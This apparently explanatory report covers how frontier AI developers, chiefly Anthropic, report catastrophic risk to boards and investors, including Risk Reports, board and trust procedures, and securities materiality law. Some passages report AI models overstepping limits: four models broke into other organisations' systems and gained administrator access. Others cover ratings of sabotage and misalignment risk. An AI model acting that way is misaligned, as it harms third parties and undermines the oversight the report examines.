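# How AI developers report risk to boards and investors, and how the risks are measured

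## Boards, investors and the language of corporate risk

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, report risks to their boards and their investors. A board's directors oversee the company's managers and answer for its major decisions. Investors supply money and want to know what might cause them to lose it. Managers can describe a risk to either group in words, as a probability and a severity, as a sum of money, or as a detailed scenario. They can measure some of an AI company's risks far better than others, and the way they describe a risk usually shows how well they can measure it.

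Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed about $895.4 billion of committed spending, most of it on computing, before it sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a slightly different total of $900.9 billion. The company also disclosed that it will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to rent computing. In the same prospectus, it wrote of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

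Anthropic publishes a recurring assessment of catastrophic risk from its models, the *Risk Report*, and has used phrases to describe how likely such a catastrophe is. In the summary of the February 2026 edition, it rated the risk of sabotage by an AI model "very low but not negligible", without giving a percentage. In August it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A change from "very low" to "low" cannot be used in a calculation the way financial figures can. For example, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists $69.8 billion of spending due within twelve months, which anyone can compare with revenue of $17 billion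 a quarter to form a view of whether the company can pay.

### What directors do, and how they come to know things

A company's board of directors appoints and removes the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and checks that managers have a working system for noticing trouble, but it does not run the company from day to day. Directors usually meet at most a few times a quarter, and many have other jobs, so they give detailed work to committees. A committee is a small group of directors that studies one subject and then either makes a recommendation to the full board or takes a decision the board has delegated to it. An audit committee examines the accounts and, in many companies, how managers handle risk. Some companies add a separate committee for risk or safety. The other directors still share responsibility for the work they delegate.

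Nearly everything directors know about a technical risk comes from the managers they supervise. An engineer sees a fault, a team leader decides whether it deserves attention, a risk officer summarizes it, and the board may receive one line in several hundred pages. In Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, the law allows directors to rely in good faith on what officers tell them. This arrangement is hard to avoid, but it means that managers choose the evidence directors use to judge them.

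Outside reviewers can help with this, depending on what they get to see. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of two Anthropic Risk Reports. Anthropic gave METR extra unpublished material for its review of the February edition, and METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risks of automated research and development. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August edition, relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Still, much like a director, reviewers who have only the internal report can test its argument but cannot look for evidence that its writers left out. The reviewers called the exercise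 "relatively lightweight" and expected different terms in future.

### Two channels

A report to the board is meant to help directors make decisions, such as whether to delay a release, pay for a second data centre or replace a manager. Because it is confidential, managers can write frankly about weaknesses that an attacker or a competitor could exploit. Its legal weight comes from the duties that directors owe the company. If a disaster follows, shareholders may sue, and a court may then examine what information the board had and what it did.

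Disclosure to investors has the narrower purpose of letting people judge what a security is worth. US law requires a company that offers shares to the public to publish a prospectus describing the main things that could harm the investment, known as risk factors. The company must disclose what is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know it, and investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission. No regulator vouches for the contents. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice on its cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy.

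The threat of lawsuits also makes these documents longer. A company may be sued for omitting a risk from a prospectus but loses little by including a remote one. Mint counted 88 risk factors over 93 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. Directors preparing for a meeting need a short list with the worst risks at the top. Anthropic writes its Risk Report to carry out its own safety policy, not as a securities filing. The company shares the report with its board and publishes it with redactions, so outsiders can read much of an argument made to directors.

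Every developer with a board has the confidential channel, but only those that sell securities to the public, or belong to a group that does, have the full public one. Anthropic (2026) announced that its shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Meta builds its models in-house; shares in Alphabet and Meta have traded for years. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors in such groups read about AI risks alongside the risks of the groups' other businesses, such as advertising or rockets. OpenAI is still private and does not plan to list before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Private companies also tell their backers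 about risk, and securities fraud law applies to what they tell them, but the public seldom sees those documents.

### An ordinary risk, from the register to the boardroom

In most large companies, both channels draw on enterprise risk management, a company-wide process for listing, scoring, assigning and reporting risks. Managers keep the results in a risk register, a table with one row for each thing that could go wrong. One row might cover a data-centre outage. If a developer earns $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, it earns about $185 million a day. If its largest data centre carries a third of its traffic, roughly $60 million of sales depends on that site each day. The remaining figures in the example are invented.

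A manager first describes the risk as an event with a cause and a consequence, such as "a failure of power or cooling at the largest site stops service to customers for more than a day." An entry such as "infrastructure problems" would be too vague to estimate. The company then names an owner, here the head of infrastructure, who has the budget to reduce the risk and must explain why if it grows.

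The owner begins with the inherent risk, which is the risk without safeguards. Records from this site and similar ones suggest a failure of that kind about once in five years, so the likelihood is about 20% a year. The failure would last two days, and the impact would be about $120 million in lost sales. The owner then takes account of the safeguards, which are backup generators, spare capacity at other sites and a rehearsed procedure for moving traffic to them. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains with these in place, has an estimated likelihood of 5% a year and an estimated impact of $40 million.

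Many companies now convert likelihood and impact into grades and plot them on a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Where managers have usable numbers they can instead calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens:

Expected loss = probability × loss = 0.05 × $40 million = $2 million a year

An outage that costs $40 million and happens in about one year out of twenty costs an average of about $2 million a year, although the cost in any given year is either nothing or $40 million. The average is good enough for setting a maintenance budget or deciding whether an insurance premium is fair. It is a poor guide to an event that would put the company out of business, because there would be no later years to average over.

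The company then compares the owner's estimate with its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the board will accept in pursuit of the company's aims. Suppose the board limits each operating risk to an expected loss of $5 million a year and a loss of $100 million from any single event. The outage is within both limits with the safeguards in place, but its $120 million impact without them would exceed the single-event limit. If the residual risk had been too high, managers could have paid for more spare capacity, bought insurance, moved the work elsewhere, or asked the board to accept the excess openly. The board receives a short entry listing the risk, its owner, the residual score, the change since the last report and whether the risk is within the limits.

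This method works because outages are common enough to leave records and because engineers can test a generator by cutting the power. Estimates of residual risk in particular depend on whether the safeguards are running. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with its contractors over eleven months. A risk owner who assumed those filters covered all traffic would have understated the residual risk for all eleven months, and later calculations would not have revealed the mistake.

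Anthropic also applies the idea of expected loss to catastrophes, but without dollar figures. It reasoned in February that if AI sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50%, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that from the catastrophic risks themselves. This is a sound way to rank dangers, but it cannot produce an amount because the starting likelihood is missing. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". Expected harm is by definition likelihood multiplied by severity, but this claim does not give a number.

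### Misuse, loss of control and who bears the harm

Most of the difficulty comes from two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use a model for damaging ends. In September 2026 Anthropic described disrupting a Russian operation that was using Claude to try to develop an autonomous swarm of military drones, according to iDNES.cz's *Anthropic odhalil pokusy o zneužití AI při vývoji biologických zbraní*. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Anthropic has reported a limited precursor in which four of its models broke into other organisations' systems, in some cases gaining administrator access and reading private information, according to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*. Full loss of control would also require that nobody could readily stop the model.

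An outage mostly hurts the company and its customers, but a weapon built with a model's help, or a model that nobody can stop, could injure, kill or otherwise harm people who never bought the product or owned a share. Most corporate risk measures cover only harm to the company, which consists of lost sales, fines, legal costs and a damaged reputation. Managers who follow these measures record harm to outsiders in the risk register only to the extent that it leads to a lawsuit, a penalty or the loss of a customer.

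Some of the harm that AI does to others comes back to the developer. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, reported new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. But the harm to a company is a poor indicator of the harm to the world. According to TRT Haber, Anthropic told investors that incidents could bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny or reputational damage whether or not any real harm resulted, so even a harmless incident can be expensive. If a model helps to design a weapon that kills people, the developer may lose little money if investigators never trace the weapon to the model. In the worst cases, limited liability also caps what shareholders can lose, however much others suffer.

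Anthropic explains in its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to The Tech Portal, four of its seven directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. The directors therefore have a duty to consider harm to the world, but no set unit for measuring it. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic judged that its development and deployment of AI to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do a number of potentially beneficial things. Anthropic was assessing its own conduct, and its summary gives no figure for either the cost or the benefit.

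## What an AI developer's board is told

Anthropic's directors normally receive a Risk Report after the company's officers have acted on it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets out this procedure, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Other developers involve their directors at different points, and several have published rules that only cover reporting to senior management. A board can delay a release if it hears about a risk beforehand. After the release, it can only ask managers to withdraw a model that people are already using, or to do better next time.

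### A Risk Report's route to the directors

Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Company specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then criticize the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The August 2026 edition also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

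Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, receive the draft with the staff's criticism and any outside comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development and deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the staff's criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

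Sending directors the internal criticism along with the report is a strength of this procedure, because a director who reads only a finished document cannot tell which of its claims the company's own specialists disputed. The outsiders' comments are listed among the papers for the two officers but not among those for the directors.

Directors must approve a Risk Report only when marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger that a developer's models add to what other developers' models already pose. In that case, the board and the Trust must both give explicit approval. A company that rates the absolute risk from its models as low doesn't need to argue from marginal risk, so it doesn't need its directors' approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who otherwise make the final decision, also makes the judgment calls about how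 to interpret the policy, and so has a large say in whether the decision goes to the board.

Anthropic used to describe the board's role differently. Its 2024 post *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* called the directors ultimately responsible for approving high-stakes decisions, such as deploying new frontier models. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggested that the company could require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, a rule that version 3.4 of the policy does not include. They thought it would add little burden and make the company meaningfully more accountable.

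A Risk Report is also a periodic review, so its timing isn't tied to the release of any particular model. Anthropic covers the models it has deployed by a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If two reports come out six months apart, a model deployed just after the first report's cutoff date might not appear in a full Risk Report for about seven months. Between reports, the company publishes a shorter analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and another within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Each new Risk Report must also discuss whether certain internal deployments since the last one still seem reasonable, so a director may be reading about a decision managers made six months earlier.

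In a full external review, Anthropic sends outside reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards finishing such reviews before the directors consider the report. For the August edition, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, so directors reading the report in August could not compare it with METR's findings. METR, which had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is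 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Unless the Trust asks for an external review, Anthropic must commission one only if a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Because the review rule depends on which models a report covers, the November finding may not make an outside review compulsory for the next report.

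The board also hears about possible breaches of the policy. Staff can report them anonymously or by name, and at least one director must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Managers update the board on these reports every quarter, including the ones they could not substantiate. Including those is sensible because managers decide which reports count as confirmed. Managers must also tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

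Directors have their strongest control over the policy itself. The board must approve every change in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Officers still make the decisions about particular models, and they can also choose to stop. In April, Anthropic (2026) made explicit that the company may pause development even where the policy does not require it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

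### The Trust and the board's safety committee

The Trust has some powers over risk information that the board lacks. Since April 2026 it has been able to require an external review of all or any section of a Risk Report, and to decide whether the review is public or private. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers but only has to consult the board. The company must also brief the Trust regularly on model training, tests of capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses.

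These powers mostly help the Trust find things out. It can withhold its approval when a decision relies on marginal risk, but it has no general power to stop a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that it also cannot dismiss Amodei directly. Its main source of influence is a special class of stock, described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that lets it elect and remove most of the directors. A trustee who thinks a Risk Report is wrong can therefore ask for a second opinion, try to persuade the directors, and finally vote with the other trustees to replace them, though that is a slow way to influence a decision about a model that is ready to launch.

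In July Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the Trust. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Christopher Stubbs followed in October. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees the Trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. That seems a fair description of the members' backgrounds, and it makes the power to call in specialists more important.

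The Trust's independence is limited because all seven co-founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees might work together to neutralize the trustees' rights.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Narasimhan is a physician-scientist who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic. That experience is relevant because drug companies must present evidence of safety to a regulator before they sell a product. Neither man made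 his career in AI research. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Risk Reports go to the whole board, and the policy gives the committee no separate role.

### How other developers involve their directors

Any board can, in principle, stop a release by instructing or replacing the chief executive. Companies differ in whether a routine process brings the release decision to the directors in time. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who actually gets to say no when a company's safety commitments conflict with its commercial interests. OpenAI has given the clearest answer on paper.

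OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and it receives regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or his delegate, who decides. The committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

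The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized and reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee now belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board, which separates him somewhat from commercial decisions. Soon after the reorganization, he told the Associated Press that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

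Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which internal councils such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve. The framework does not give the directors of Alphabet, the parent company, a role in this process. In 2025, Alphabet agreed to settle a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust violations by spending $500 million on compliance over ten years and creating a separate board committee for risk and compliance. The lawsuit did not concern catastrophic AI risk, but directors could discuss that risk in the new committee.

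Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, staff document a model's dangerous capabilities before and after safeguards are applied, and executive officers or their delegates decide whether to approve deployment. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees the company's work on responsible AI in general, but the framework has no timetable for telling directors about frontier risks.

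Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 lets a leadership team ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve a release. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not mitigate, but it did not give that decision to the board. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman and controls most of the shareholder votes, so the other directors would find it hard to overrule him.

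xAI published a *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025 in which it planned to make designated risk owners responsible for reducing particular dangers. It set out no reports to directors. SpaceX's directors now oversee xAI's models alongside rockets and satellites.

| Developer and date of procedure | Who makes the first decision | What directors receive | Directors' stated power over a release |
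|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report every three to six months, after approval; quarterly updates on alleged breaches | Must approve if marginal risk plays a major part |
| OpenAI (2024–2025) | Chief executive or delegate, advised by an internal group | Briefings on major releases; regular technical and monitoring reports | Safety committee can halt a release; board can reverse a decision |
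| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Internal councils | No schedule in the framework | None in the framework |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executive officers or delegates | General oversight of responsible AI; no schedule in the framework | None in the framework |
| Meta (February 2025) | Leadership team | No schedule in the framework | None in the framework |
| xAI (August 2025) | Designated risk owners manage each danger | No schedule in the framework | None in the framework |

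A safety framework is only one of a board's sources, and directors at any of these companies may receive confidential briefings. The frameworks show which companies have publicly committed to telling their directors about risks, so an outsider could notice if they failed to.

### What the law expects directors to know

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty to try to stay informed. It is named after *In re Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders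 who sue must prove bad faith, which is much more than carelessness, and most of these lawsuits fail.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, after three people died from listeria in its products. The company had food-safety staff and manuals, and government inspectors visited its plants. But the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must pass on bad test results. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make their own effort to oversee it, not just rely on managers to comply with regulations.

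The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors did not discuss it regularly, and managers brought it up when they chose to. The court let the main claim against the directors go ahead, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. In both cases, the judges decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough to continue, and no court finally ruled that the directors had broken their duty.

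Few things seem more "mission critical" to a frontier developer than whether its models are safe. Anthropic's directors still look well protected on the first branch of the test, because they receive written reports and quarterly updates and have a safety committee. The second branch concerns how directors respond to a warning. If an outside reviewer tells a company that it may have crossed a danger threshold, the board would be wise to discuss the finding and record its response, because shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can ask for the minutes. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have a similar duty to watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards.

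Courts have used the doctrine mainly against boards that failed to oversee compliance with the law, and they are reluctant to use it against boards that misjudged a lawful business risk. After hackers used SolarWinds' software to reach thousands of its customers, shareholders sued, alleging that its board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, finding no sign of bad faith and noting that the shareholders had not shown that the company had broken any cybersecurity law. This leaves a gap for AI, because a developer could run a grave risk of catastrophe without breaking any law.

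California has narrowed this gap with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A serious departure from that framework can now break the law, and Delaware judges expect directors to watch for that kind of failure. Anthropic keeps the framework it wrote to comply with such laws separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in the policy would not automatically break the law.

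People outside the company gain little from these lawsuits, because shareholders bring them on the company's behalf and any damages normally go to the company. Anthropic has a duty to balance outsiders' interests with its stockholders', but this adds little protection because under Delaware law only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it. For a listed company, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Other states have their own rules. Texas, where SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware in 2024, now lets listed companies set a minimum holding of up to 3% of the shares for anyone who sues on their behalf.

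The European Union has been more specific about who should do what. Its *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to the safety and security chapter promise to define responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company and to provide the people, money and computing power that the work needs. The Code also contains a model arrangement, and a company that adopts it can presume that it has allocated responsibility properly:

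- A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their own work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and does not run any of that core business.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the overseeing body assurance that the whole system works.

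The third of these would be awkward for some developers. When Anthropic updated its policy in October 2024, it named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. A chief scientist does much of the core work that a risk officer is supposed to monitor. The Code does not forbid this, because a signatory can comply in another way or give the monitoring job to someone else. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

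### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had unusually wide freedom to act because, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explained, they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Within days, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

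Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had not known in advance about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT and had learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey describes one such case in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the safety board had approved only one.

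OpenAI disputed the significance of Toner's examples. Bret Taylor, who had become the board's chairman, replied that the company was disappointed that Toner continued to revisit the matter. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed former directors and executives and examined more than 30,000 documents. The reviewers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also concluded that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check its findings against Toner's examples.

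The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because they doubt what he tells them about safety, even if they do not think any particular product is dangerous. The ChatGPT example also does not depend on dishonesty. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, built on technology that was already available to developers, and few people there expected it to become so popular. If managers tell the board only about launches they expect to be important, the board will not hear about those whose importance the managers underestimate.

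Toner's request for the approval records shows that one well-chosen question can do a lot, but the directors were poorly placed to check anything else. Ilya Sutskever, a director who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had prepared a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors, and that much of the evidence had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The directors depended on executives for evidence against another executive and had no staff of their own to verify it. When employees and investors demanded reasons, the directors had no finished investigation to show them.

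### Giving the board its own source of information

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that AI developers should adapt a standard way of dividing up risk management that banks and many other large companies already use. The first line is the researchers and product managers, who create the risks and are responsible for managing them. The second is a chief risk officer and specialist staff, who help the first line with its methods and challenge its conclusions. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing what they claim and report to the board instead of to the executives whose work they examine.

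Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that an internal audit team could find ineffective safeguards, give directors a more accurate view of the risk and offer whistleblowers someone to approach. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. Internal auditors often spend most of their time on financial controls.

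Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for its contractors, and the gap took eleven months to uncover. An internal auditor making monthly checks might have found it within weeks. A Risk Report lists the safeguards its conclusions depend on, so the auditor could pick several, pull the records for a random week and check that each had run on all the traffic it was supposed to cover. This requires access and persistence more than a theory of how AI systems become dangerous.

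In 2024 Anthropic described its board, supported by the Trust and outside partners, as the third line of defence. That does not quite fit Schuett's scheme, in which the third line exists to inform the board. Directors who meet a few times a quarter cannot inspect logs or interview engineers, so they would still need someone to do it for them. A chief risk officer would help with a different problem, which is that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both oversees the policy and approves decisions under it. An executive who has just approved a release is badly placed to tell the directors it was a mistake.

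Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors are good enough to recognize a bad practice. The last drawback is serious because few people understand the newest AI models, and most of those who do work for the developers.

A broader objection is that boards already receive more information than they can use. To decide whether hidden misalignment in a model is "very unlikely", directors must judge tests that researchers dispute. A drug-company executive or a former White House official may be no better able to do that after a fourth report than after the first. Extra reports could make things worse by making important information harder to find, or by letting managers say later that the board knew about a risk.

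This objection is strong where the science is uncertain, but it does not apply to everything a board needs to know. Blue Bell's directors could have understood a positive listeria test without being microbiologists, but they needed a rule requiring someone to tell them about it. Directors of AI developers can similarly ask whether a safeguard was switched on, which employees objected to a release, and what result would have led managers to cancel it. For harder questions, a board can recruit an expert as a director, as OpenAI did with Kolter, or hire one from outside. METR's study of Anthropic required staff interviews and about eleven weeks of access to internal data. A two-person committee could not do that work itself, but it could insist on seeing the results before the next release.

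## What investors are told

A director who doubts a Risk Report can ask to see the evidence behind it, but an investor usually has only what the company publishes. If the company sells shares in the United States, the minimum it must publish depends on what a reasonable investor would find important. Lawyers now have to apply that standard to AI products that some of their makers think could kill everyone, although the Supreme Court developed it in two cases about company takeovers.

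### What counts as material

The definition of "material" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC and wanted to acquire all of its assets. Northway, another TSC shareholder, sued because the two companies had left facts out of the document that asked shareholders to approve the deal. An appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this too broad. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important because it would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. The justices feared that a looser test would lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". They sent the case back because none of the omissions was so plainly material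 that Northway could win without a trial.

The same test has applied to fraud in buying and selling shares since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* in 1988. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although its managers had been meeting with managers from Combustion Engineering. Combustion eventually offered $46 a share, and people who had sold too early sued. Merger talks often fail, so the court needed a way to decide when an uncertain event is material. It adopted an earlier appeals court's formula, which weighs both the event's probability and its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity".

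The justices refused to set a fixed point, such as agreement on a price, at which merger talks become material. They endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's reasoning that a merger is the death of a small company, so news of one can become material early, even though most talks at that stage fail. To judge how likely a merger was, a court should look at what the company's leaders did, including board resolutions and instructions to bankers. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be the Risk Report its directors received and what they decided after reading it. Board papers can therefore become evidence of what the company should have told investors.

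Choi's (2008) encyclopedia entry, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, points out that the court in that case never said how large the product of probability and magnitude must be for information to be material, so the threshold could be $1 million or $10 million. Choi adds that jurors who know a disaster happened may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Securities Misrepresentations or Omissions Materiality*, written for federal courts in California and other western states, tells jurors to judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement.

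### A tiny probability and an unlimited loss

Basic's test gives an absurd result for human extinction if it is applied as plain arithmetic. If the loss is infinite, its product with any probability above zero is also infinite, and every company with a conceivable link to a global catastrophe would have to disclose it. The court had already rejected such a low threshold in TSC, where it agreed that "might" was "too suggestive of mere possibility, however unlikely".

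In practice the loss that counts has a ceiling, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal. With two invented probabilities of losing all of it, the expected losses are:

1 in 100: 0.01 × $1.1 trillion = $11 billion

1 in 1,000,000: 0.000001 × $1.1 trillion = $1.1 million

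Any investor would want to know about the $11 billion, but hardly anyone would change a decision about a trillion-dollar company over $1.1 million. The formula would give the same sums for an ordinary bankruptcy of Anthropic as for human extinction.

The materiality test also suits extinction risk less well than it suits risks to a single company. The Ninth Circuit's instruction concerns facts that matter in deciding whether to buy or sell a particular security. If a catastrophe would wipe out every share and bond, someone who avoids Anthropic's shares is about as exposed to it as someone who buys them. But if a cyberattack by one developer's model led courts and regulators to shut that developer down, its shareholders would lose everything while most other investments survived, so they have an obvious reason to want a warning.

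Some people at frontier developers have said there is a large chance that AI will destroy humanity, so a prospectus that left out this risk as too unlikely would have been hard to defend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put it above 10% within a decade, according to *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (Hindustan Times).

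### What the disclosure rules require

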